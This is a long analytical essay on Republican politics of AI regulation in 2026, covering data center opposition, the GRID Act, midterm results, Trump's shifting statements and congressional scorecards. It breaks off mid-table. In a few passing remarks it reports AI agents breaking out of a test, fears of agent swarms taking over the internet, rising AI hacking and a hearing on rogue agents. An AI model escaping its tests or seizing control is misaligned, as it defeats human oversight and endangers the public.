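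Hawley's proposal on jobs is the more modest. It would make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI, which would give Congress better figures but would not prevent layoffs. In the 2026 campaign, fears about work often merged with anger at data centers. Elliott (2026), in *The GOP's Data Center Panic*, describes voters who saw the buildings as a drain on resources and a possible threat to jobs. Trump argued the opposite, saying that August that if he were a mayor or governor, he would "absolutely want" a large data center because of the jobs and taxes. Leicht had expected Republicans to answer fears of job losses in roughly this way. Both sides could be right, since a town can gain construction work while AI replaces office workers elsewhere.

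### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A large data center can raise electricity bills in two ways. The local utility may have to build new lines and power plants to serve it, and may spread part of the cost over all its customers. The extra demand can also raise the price of electricity. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on new equipment for one center, and the center's payments cover $60 million. If 400,000 households split the rest equally, each household's bill rises by $100 a year.

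Towns have other complaints, including noise, air pollution and secret deals between developers and local officials. Levy (2026) reports in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026. The largest projects need a lot of land, so developers moved into rural areas, where conservative ranchers and farmers joined left-leaning environmental groups in opposing the projects. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex, farmers worried about losing water during a drought. A water lawyer who described those worries to Levy came from a pecan-farming family and was running for county office as a Republican.

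### What the GRID Act would require

In February 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or GRID Act. Its main rule would ban building or running a private data center that needs at least 20 megawatts of power unless all its electricity, including backup power, came from sources off the public grid. The rule would take effect 180 days after enactment, and breaking it would cost at least $1 million a day, the same minimum as in Hawley's testing bill.

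Data centers already in operation could stay on the grid for up to ten years if they held a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate", which the operator would have to renew every year. Before issuing one, the energy secretary would study how the center's connection costs were shared, how much it added to peak demand and how it affected local and regional power prices. The secretary would issue the certificate only if the center did not raise customers' rates, and would give priority to residential rates. An operator could also qualify by paying to offset the increase. In the invented example, that payment would be $40 million a year, plus enough to offset any rise in the general price of electricity.

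The bill would also make companies publish their past and expected power and water use, their land purchases for data centers, and their agreements with utilities and governments. Anyone building an off-grid power source would need a project labor agreement, a contract with construction unions, which is an unusual demand for a Republican.

E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers* called Hawley's data center bill one of the more aggressive proposals and reported that congressional Republicans were far from agreeing on a strategy. Hawley still presented the bill as loyal to the president. His office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026), quotes Trump saying he never wants Americans to pay higher bills because of data centers. It also promises that the bill would "guarantee no increase" in utility prices, which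 is too strong because a data center with its own gas plant would still compete for fuel with the plants that supply households.

### Republican reversals before the election

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". By August 2026 he had announced a pause on new data centers. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, proposed blocking data centers that could use Chinese technology and holding them responsible if AI "undermined" children's safety.

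Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, had supported data center construction but called that month for a one-year moratorium. In Florida, Representative Byron Donalds mocked opponents of data centers during his campaign for governor, saying, "There ain't no bans coming." A few weeks later he spent more than $2 million on one advertisement promising to "protect" the state from data centers, and he won the Republican primary.

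Donalds's advertisement is useful evidence about Republican primary voters but much weaker evidence of what he believes. Abbott's pause is also weak evidence of his beliefs, since it ended soon after the election. Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, dates the announcement to September, although Elliott had reported a pause in August. An automated system kept issuing construction permits for a month, and the state later suspended the permits given to 17 data centers. In November, after Abbott lost, the state's environmental agency resumed approvals at his office's direction. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called the moratorium "a scam" that he would probably lift right after the election.

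In Wisconsin, pressure from a Republican led a Democrat to take a tougher position on data centers. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley" and attacked the state's tax incentives for the industry. Crowley had opposed any moratorium, but he later supported one and also supported ending the sales tax exemption for data centers. This race does not fit the expectation that Republicans will defend the AI industry.

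### The November 2026 races and local votes

Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). In *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, Mathis (2026) quotes Politico's judgment that the winners in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had promised to restrict data center development. The table shows five races in which at least one candidate took a clear position.

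| Race | Democrat | Republican | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa: moratorium until the legislature acts | Greg Abbott: paused approvals after promoting AI development | Hinojosa won, with 56% in the election-night count |
| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown: attacked public money for data centers | Jon Husted: wrote a bill to make data centers pay for their power | Brown won, 50–45 |
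| South Carolina Senate | Annie Andrews: ran ads against "Data Center Darline" | Darline Graham: campaigned with Trump, who promoted data centers | Andrews won, leading about 51–47 with 86% counted |
| Michigan Senate | Abdul El-Sayed: data centers should pay for their power and limit water use | Mike Rogers: one-year moratorium | Rogers lost |
| Wisconsin governor | David Crowley: came to support a moratorium | Tom Tiffany: opposed tax incentives | Crowley won |

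Hinojosa was the first Democrat to win the Texas governorship since 1990 (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*). In the state's Senate race, James Talarico beat Paxton 55 to 43 percent. Texas elected a Democratic agriculture commissioner, Clayton Tucker. He told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers had been critical because ranchers everywhere were afraid of losing their water.

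In Ohio, data centers worried Republican strategists. In a leaked memo, the party's Senate campaign committee called the issue "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Brown accused Husted in advertisements of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted's bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment their data centers needed. Trump said he would sign it, but it failed to pass.

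South Carolina was the bigger surprise. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to Silverman and Frank's *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* (2026). Darline Graham had taken the seat after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham, who had discussed a national AI regulator at the 2023 hearing. Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026) gives the partial count in the table. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Andrews's advertisements portrayed Graham as caring more about the president's data center than about the cost of living.

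In Georgia, Jon Ossoff also held his Senate seat for the Democrats, winning by 59 to 41 percent. The state's other Democratic senator, Raphael Warnock, was not on the ballot but had called in August for a statewide moratorium. He would have lifted it only for projects that did not raise bills, cause pollution or depend on secret agreements.

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states. The side favouring restrictions won all but one, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, or all but two, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned centers using more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned them outright. One Wisconsin community will require voters to approve any development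 costing more than $450 million. But Harwood, North Dakota, rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

### Other reasons Republicans lost

Republicans had many other problems. Three-quarters of voters described the economy as not good or poor, according to ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026). Trump was unpopular on nearly every issue. Calvin Jillson, a political scientist in Dallas, told Radcliffe that Abbott had done "nothing in particular wrong" apart from being visibly part of the Republican team.

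In an October NBC News poll, only 3 percent of voters named data centers as the country's most important issue, but in exit polls 56 percent called them a major factor in their vote. A person can give both answers, since people asked about one subject may call it important without ranking it first. Electricity is also part of the cost of living, so some voters who named prices as their main concern may have been thinking of data centers too.

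Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Democrats may also have run those ads mainly in harder races. Abbott and Rogers both lost after changing position, so opposing data centers was not enough to save a Republican that year. It may have narrowed their losses, but the results alone cannot show by how much.

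### Restraint or the start of sorting

Voters may be pulling Republicans toward restraint. The candidates' reversals fit this reading, as do the winners' positions. A project that tracks data center politics found that 32 of the 34 governors whose victories had been called supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The 32 almost certainly include Republicans. If both parties move toward restrictions together, opinion can change a great deal without partisan sorting.

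Alternatively, Democrats may have claimed the issue, and partisan sorting may have begun. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) describes a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground races. Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, wants politicians to believe this, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium two weeks after the election. Trump had taken the other side in August, when he posted that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to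 end up "backwards and poor". Legislators' records already differ more by party on data centers than on other AI issues, according to Newsweek's scorecard.

Republican voters had not followed Trump by November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans opposed one too. The first finding does not by itself show sorting, because if 54 percent of voters chose Democrats and opposition were equally common in both parties, 54 percent of opponents would still have voted Democratic. The exit polls therefore count against sorting among voters on local projects, although people who don't want a data center nearby may not want to stop construction across the country.

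Among politicians, the evidence for sorting is stronger. Democratic leaders in the House now want a national pause, while the Republican president wants more construction. Republicans could also react as they did on climate change, when they backed away from a cause that had become associated with Democrats. Abbott's reversal after losing is one early case, but an outgoing governor has less reason than most to care what voters think, so Republicans who face voters in 2028 will provide a better test.

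### Hawley's moratorium and catastrophic risk

On 11 November Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium on data centers. He included it in a list of things for Senate Republicans to do before they lost their majority, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. In September he had introduced a bill to deny large technology companies special tax breaks for building data centers in low-income areas, according to a Washington Examiner report reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*.

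Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names Roger Marshall of Kansas and Husted as possible Republican allies. Marshall had said in July that he would support local moratoriums, and Husted wanted companies to pay for their own power, but neither position amounts to support for a national halt. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem but that a nationwide moratorium was a blunt and costly solution. He preferred that developers pay the extra costs they create.

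Opposition to data centers does not show whether someone is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. A rancher with no opinion about superintelligence may support a ban to protect a well, while someone who fears superintelligence may support the same ban because advanced AI needs enormous computing power. Hawley has sponsored both the GRID Act and the testing bill, but most of the Republicans who changed position in 2026 gave reasons unrelated to losing control of AI.

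The GRID Act would do little about that danger. SpaceX's planned $24 billion data center in Texas, for example, will have its own gas plant with 35 turbines. If the data center drew nothing from the grid, it could meet the bill's power rule and train a model of any size. A national moratorium would do more, because it would limit the growth of computing power in the United States. Companies could still build abroad, though, or train better models in their existing data centers.

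Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill in March to pause new data centers while lawmakers wrote rules for AI. Hawley's spokesperson said that his moratorium would last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise people's electricity rates. Construction could then resume without any new rule on what AI systems may do.

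## The president, party leaders and donors who favour light regulation

Hawley wants Congress to restrain AI companies, but President Trump, his advisers and the party's congressional leaders, who have the most power over federal policy, have mostly wanted to leave the companies alone. Their record is the strongest evidence for the prediction that Republicans would oppose AI safety rules. That record became less clear-cut in the autumn of 2026, when several leaders, eventually including Trump, said they were open to guardrails.

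### The administration's policy in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, as he had promised in Iowa. He did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months later, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and repeated his earlier suspicion of large companies that ask for safety rules. He also promised that AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them.

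In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which mostly recommended removing regulations, building data centers and exporting American technology. It also suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, an idea repeated in Trump's December order against state AI laws. But it also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. This is close to what Dean Ball, who helped write the plan, had hoped for in 2024. The plan created no binding safety duties for developers, so it also fits the prediction that Republicans would oppose safety rules.

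### The case for light regulation

Trump's most frequent argument concerns China. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the most capable systems may eventually be Chinese, and an American safety law would not make those systems safe. This is a serious argument against slowing development, but a much weaker one against testing. Suppose American models are eight months ahead. If a mandatory test delays each release by a month while developers continue training the next model, the lead falls to seven months and stays there. If a law instead halved the pace of American progress and China's pace didn't change, the lead would disappear in 16 months.

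The economic argument is easier to verify. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that investment in data centers has sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development one weekend in September 2026, stocks slipped on Monday morning. But the article says the rising market has increased the investment accounts of higher-income Americans, which may be why this argument has not won over populists who speak for working people.

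The tech right also worries about free speech. An official who can block a model could withhold approval until it gives the political answers the official prefers. That is a good reason to be wary of broad licensing powers, but a weaker one to oppose a narrow test of whether a model can break into computers or help someone build a weapon. The administration has itself used federal power to influence what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

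Ted Cruz often compares AI to the internet in the 1990s, when Washington regulated lightly and American companies pulled ahead of European ones. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that hinder their products. Because his comparison works best for dangers that Congress can correct after they appear, it does not help much with a system that could cause irreversible harm before Congress had time to respond.

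Trump has argued nearly the opposite of Cruz's complaint about rent-seeking, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both could be right, but only about different rules. A limit on computing power, unlike costly tests, would do the most harm to the companies training the largest models.

David Sacks, Trump's longtime AI adviser, has attacked people who warn of catastrophic AI risk, whom critics dismissively call "doomers". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In September 2026, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election. Other Trump allies have since campaigned against effective altruism, a movement whose donors have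 funded much AI safety research.

Those donors exist, but who pays for a warning has no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The attacks may still influence Republicans, because a voter who learns that fear of AI comes from Biden's former staff has a partisan reason to dismiss it. AE Studio was already worried about this in 2024.

### Money from both sides

In August 2025 supporters of the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others initially committed more than $100 million to it. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump.

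Two former members of Congress, the Utah Republican Chris Stewart and the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, founded a rival network called Public First to help candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. fits Don Beyer's fear that AI companies would give heavily to one party, but Leading the Future supports candidates in both. Its first public target was a Democrat, the New York legislator Alex Bores, who had sponsored a state bill on frontier models. Public First also works with both parties and paid for advertisements supporting Marsha Blackburn.

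The 2026 election was a poor test of whether donors can punish Republican skeptics. None of the four Republican senators who led the opposition to the state-law moratorium had to defend a Senate seat that year. Blackburn was running for governor, and the others do not face voters until 2028 or later. Donors therefore had no chance to unseat one of them in a Senate primary, the way Richard Lugar's opponents unseated him in 2012. The money may still have kept some less prominent Republicans quiet, since a threat can work even if nobody carries it out. But Republicans running in 2026 also had to consider voters who were angry about data centers, and campaigns spent far more on television ads mentioning data centers than Leading the Future had at its launch.

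### The "hoax" posts of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The next day Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He gave no details and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

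On 14 September Trump went much further, posting that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over." Basu notes that Trump placed fear of AI alongside climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. This was an unusually clear elite cue, since Trump told Republicans both what to think and which party held the opposite view.

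Trump's own staff may have been less certain. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes an administration quietly split over whether to rein in AI.

Many Republicans in Congress openly disagreed with the president, in what an MS NOW report summarized by Raw Story called "an unusually broad break". Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota described Trump's stance as "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was real and that anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. John Kennedy, who in 2023 had imagined a "berserk wing" of the AI community, now worried that AI could become something like an independent species that no longer worked for people. Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who usually support Trump, also disagreed with him.

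MS NOW's count of more than a dozen is high for a party that rarely contradicts Trump, but Republicans held more than 250 seats in the two chambers. Tillis was also retiring, so he had little to lose. *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026) found that some Republicans were following Trump's lead.

### Thune and Johnson

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, responded to Trump's posts the same day, telling reporters that AI carried "potential consequential risks" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He also wanted a "light touch" and complained that some people always describe the worst case.

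Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would make developers of frontier models guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. Cruz was helping him prepare to reintroduce it. This weakens the claim that Republican leaders oppose safety rules, because Thune controls the Senate's schedule and Cruz chairs the committee that would handle the bill. But they had not yet released the text. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations and opposed a light-touch approach.

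House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by saying the president was calling only the doomsday predictions a hoax, and he linked the alarm to the approaching election. That reading of Trump's remarks is generous, since Trump had also dismissed the need for any guardrail except himself. Johnson conceded that Congress "may need to do something", but he told reporters the next day that companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wished, according to Roll Call. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the country would lose its lead over China.

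The table compares what six Republicans said that month.

| Republican | On the danger | On rules for advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | A "hoax" | Existing powers and a strong president are enough |
| Mike Johnson | Overstated | Companies should police themselves, though Congress may need to act |
| Ted Cruz | Suspected companies of seeking market dominance | Working on Thune's bill |
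| John Thune | Potentially consequential | Federal oversight with a light touch |
| Thom Tillis | "Not a hoax" | Industry should start, and Congress could make some of its rules law |
| Josh Hawley | Serious, but unsure about extinction | Mandatory federal testing |

Believing that AI is dangerous does not reliably predict support for regulating it. Tillis contradicted Trump more bluntly than Thune did but would have given the industry a larger role in writing the rules. Cruz distrusted the warnings but was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. A count of Republicans who rejected the word "hoax" therefore overstates how many would vote for a safety law.

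### From the accord to Trump's November statements

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. NPR reports that its steps for the companies included:

- strong internal controls
- an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls worked
- a committee of the company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports.

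Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it was voluntary, and some companies were already taking similar steps. The accord said that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". On the same day, Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology. The accord would resemble a modest safety law if it were mandatory, so its main weakness is that companies can ignore it without penalty.

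Five days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Vance and Sacks among the members and says the group must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility. The report is therefore due by 1 February 2027. ABC News (2026), in its report on Clayton's appointment, gives the group's stated aim as keeping America in the lead and protecting the interests of all Americans. The group also plans to consult religious organizations, a small step toward the council that evangelical ministers requested in 2025.

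Trump's tone changed again after Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November. He told *60 Minutes* that AI's dangers were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards but did not want rules that would leave America a distant second to China, according to a Chinese summary of the interview (凤凰网, *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国*, 2026). He did not make clear how strict the safeguards should be. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

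The two November statements are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary audits or a light law, but they are hard to reconcile with a law like the one Hawley wants.

### Did Republicans follow the president?

Thune, Cramer and the others who spoke to MS NOW did not become more dismissive of AI risk after 14 September, which suggests that Republican politicians do not simply follow Trump's cues. Johnson sounded much like Trump, but he had called the fears overstated the day before Trump's posts, so he may not have changed his mind. Some Republicans had also ignored Trump's cues on data centers before September. Bobic (2026), in *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution*, reported on 2 September that many of the party's candidates were promising to pause construction while the president promoted it.

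Politicians can defer to a president without agreeing with him. Kight and colleagues found that Republicans did not question Trump's ability to lead on AI regulation, though they claimed a role for Congress. The day after the posts, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch. That week the House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs, then left until after the election without acting on the danger of advanced models. Trump had persuaded few of his critics, but they did not force a vote that would have tested him.

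Trump moved some way toward his Republican critics in the two months after the posts. He went from calling the danger a hoax to calling it manageable, and from rejecting guardrails to saying he did not mind them. The critics may not have caused this change. By the end of September, Leubsdorf (2026), in *Trump's adamant AI stance*, was already describing Trump's position as a burden on Republican candidates. The election also gave Trump a reason to sound cooperative, whatever Cramer or Thune thought, because Democrats would control Congress from January. His statement on 19 November suggests that his policy had changed less than his tone.

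The rapid improvement in AI's hacking abilities during 2026 could also explain both Trump's softer tone and the growing concern among Republicans. Trump issued his fuller order in June, the same month Lori Trahan cited Mythos as a reason to work with Jay Obernolte. Nathaniel Moran's kill-switch bill and the letter from Republican attorneys general both came soon after the Hugging Face attack, and neither depended on a cue from Trump.

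Hacking explains Trump's behaviour less well, because he called the danger a hoax two months after the Hugging Face attack. It also cannot explain why Hawley introduced his testing bill in 2025. It is plausible that the attacks made more Republicans willing to voice concern and that the election made Trump more willing to accommodate them.

Trump may also object less to government control of AI than to rules that limit his own choices. His administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models, and on 14 September he boasted that it had stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic before, so the ban is weak evidence of concern about safety. But a convinced accelerationist would be unlikely to boast about restraining an AI company. People who expected Republicans to want little government involvement in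 AI did not foresee a president who would oppose general rules but use federal power against a particular developer.

In the next Congress, Trump will find it harder to support guardrails without saying which ones. Until January, Republican leaders can keep a safety bill off the floor. After that, Democrats will control the schedule, and a bill could reach Trump's desk if enough Republican senators help them overcome a filibuster. He would then have to decide whether to sign binding rules for advanced AI.

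## What surveys and voting records show about the two parties

The Republicans who contradicted Trump in September 2026 were a small share of the party's members of Congress, so their statements cannot show where the average Republican stands. Two news organizations tried to find out in 2026 by rating members individually, but they disagreed about how divided Congress was. Polls of voters show a gap between the parties that has reversed direction since 2023.

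### Newsweek's scorecard

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Newsweek's launch article, says the magazine rated 537 members using their votes, the bills they sponsored and their public statements. Each member has scores for safety, regulation, jobs and the economy, national security, and data centers.

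The parties were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security, which includes competition with China, Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9. Newsweek described the averages on safety, regulation and jobs as close too, and concluded that data centers were the one area where party predicted a member's position. If that is right, the prediction about the average Republican legislator has failed badly, because it was about safety and regulation.

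I would not lean on it that heavily.

Congress has held few recorded votes on AI, and the best known of them went 99–1, so most of the safety scores must be based on statements and sponsorships. Many members have said little about advanced models. If members without a clear record are scored near the middle of the scale, the party averages will be closer together than the parties' actual views. Suppose 40 percent of each party has a clear record on safety, with those Republicans at 4 and those Democrats at 2, and everyone else gets a 3. The party averages are then 3.4 and 2.6, a gap of 0.8, although the members with known views are 2 points apart. The data center scores are probably less distorted, because voters had pushed so many members to take a position.

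### Boosters who lost their seats

The day after the November election, Newsweek reported that the members with the most favourable records on AI were the most likely to have lost. In the House, 13 of the 15 defeated Republicans, or 87 percent, were boosters. Judging whether boosters were more likely to lose also requires knowing their share of all House Republicans. The table assumes, for illustration, a total of 220 House Republicans.

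| Boosters among 220 House Republicans | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 154 (70%) | 13 of 154 (8.4%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) |
| 191 (87%) | 13 of 191 (6.8%) | 2 of 29 (6.9%) |
| 209 (95%) | 13 of 209 (6.2%) | 2 of 11 (18.2%) |

The 13 defeats could mean that boosters were more vulnerable than their colleagues, equally vulnerable or less so, depending on what share of House Republicans were boosters. Even if only 70 percent were, chance could explain the result, since a random draw of 15 members would include at least 13 boosters about one time in eight. Defeated members also tend to come from competitive districts, where Republicans were at risk of losing that year whatever they had said about AI.

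Newsweek reported that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. The higher figure may include Darline Graham, whom Newsweek counted as a third case because she had received $4.5 million from the AI industry. By score alone, most of the five were not boosters.

### A rival count

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS found that Congress was split largely by party on AI. Mathur collected statements and bills and labelled the 256 members with enough material as positive, critical or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent of the Democrats were positive, and about the same share of the Republicans were critical. Among members who were not mixed, a guess based only on party would have been right about 80 percent of the time.

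Mathur emailed every member to check the labels. So many Democratic offices objected to "critical" that a dozen Democrats moved to "mixed". Without those changes, the critical share of Democrats would have been close to 70 percent. Only one Republican office asked for a different label, saying its boss was very positive about AI. In June, at least, Republicans were more comfortable being known for supporting AI than Democrats were being known for opposing it.

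Part of the disagreement with Newsweek comes from method. Mathur left out members who had said too little, so they could not bring the averages closer together. But Mathur also gave each member a single label, so a Republican who wanted faster permits for power lines and data centers could count as positive about AI without having said anything about testing models. Mathur treated sponsoring the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, as one sign that a member was critical. AIP's *GUARDRAILS Act of 2026* (2026) lists 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. A Republican might decline to sponsor the bill out of loyalty to the president, whatever they thought of AI.

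Timing may matter too, since Mathur finished before the Hugging Face breach in July and Newsweek published its scorecard in September. NOTUS's count is probably the better guide to how members felt about AI in general that summer. Newsweek's separate categories are better for testing the prediction, but only if its safety scores reflect agreement rather than members' silence on the issue.

Mathur's interviews suggest that cooperation between the parties in Congress declined quickly. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who produced a 253-page report with 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, one of the Democrats, said that all 24 members had backed the recommendations. By 2026 Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, thought much of that cooperation had "ground to a halt", and he partly blamed Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term. Republicans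 Vince Fong and Troy Downing instead said that Democrats wanted heavier regulation than they did, though none of the Republicans Mathur interviewed wanted to leave AI entirely unregulated.

Party averages also hide disagreements within each party. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* described several in August 2026. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, had ordered a one-year pause on data centers, while Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, wanted a longer one. On the right, Humans First said it spoke for Trump's voters, but sources close to the administration said the group had no influence in the White House. Progressives and libertarian Republicans sought common ground on limiting AI surveillance.

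### Votes that do not separate the parties

Recorded votes are normally a better measure than statements, but those Congress has held on AI mostly show agreement. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Republican-led Tennessee and Texas also passed their AI laws by wide margins. As with the GUARD Act, this may only mean that the bills were easy to support, and leaders have not scheduled votes on harder proposals, such as mandatory testing of advanced models.

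Sponsor lists have the opposite problem. Members choose whether to sign, so a bill that one party writes to attack the other's president will draw sponsors mostly from that party. The GUARDRAILS Act and the Take It Down Act are extreme cases, and neither shows how Republicans would vote on a safety bill that their leaders had agreed to bring up.

### Statements about catastrophic risk

Neither Newsweek nor NOTUS separated catastrophic risk from other worries about AI. Zephaniah Roe, a LessWrong contributor, tried to do so in January 2026 in *What Washington Says About AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Roe had one AI model search for public statements by every member of Congress and another score them. The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members.

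Roe found no obvious party split in how seriously members of Congress took AGI, but those most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats. The post names 21 members who took AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders. By Roe's descriptions, nine of the ten Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with at most four of the ten Republicans. The other six worried mainly or only about losing a race to China. A Republican who comes to believe that AI will be extremely powerful may therefore want to build it faster.

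Roe called the scores noisy, and a reader who worked in politics warned that members can voice concern about a danger and still vote against every bill that addresses it. The sample of 21 is also small. But the pattern fits the September hearing on rogue agents, where Rick Scott and Joni Ernst turned the discussion to China while Democrats asked for safety standards.

By November the number of worried members appeared much larger. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Amram also used an AI model for the first round of grading, then checked nearly all the senators by hand but fewer of the House members. Democrats will have enough seats in both chambers that all 162 could be Democrats, so the totals do not show how far concern has spread among Republicans.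 The two counts also used different grading rules, so the rise since January may not be a real trend.

### How the party gap among voters has moved

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked people since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026 (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The 2026 survey sampled 3,488 adults (SSRS 2026).

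That total stayed steady even as the parties' levels of concern changed. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, compared the parties using a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but their concern fell after 2023 while Democrats' concern kept rising. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found similar movements on two other questions. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

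| Question and date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
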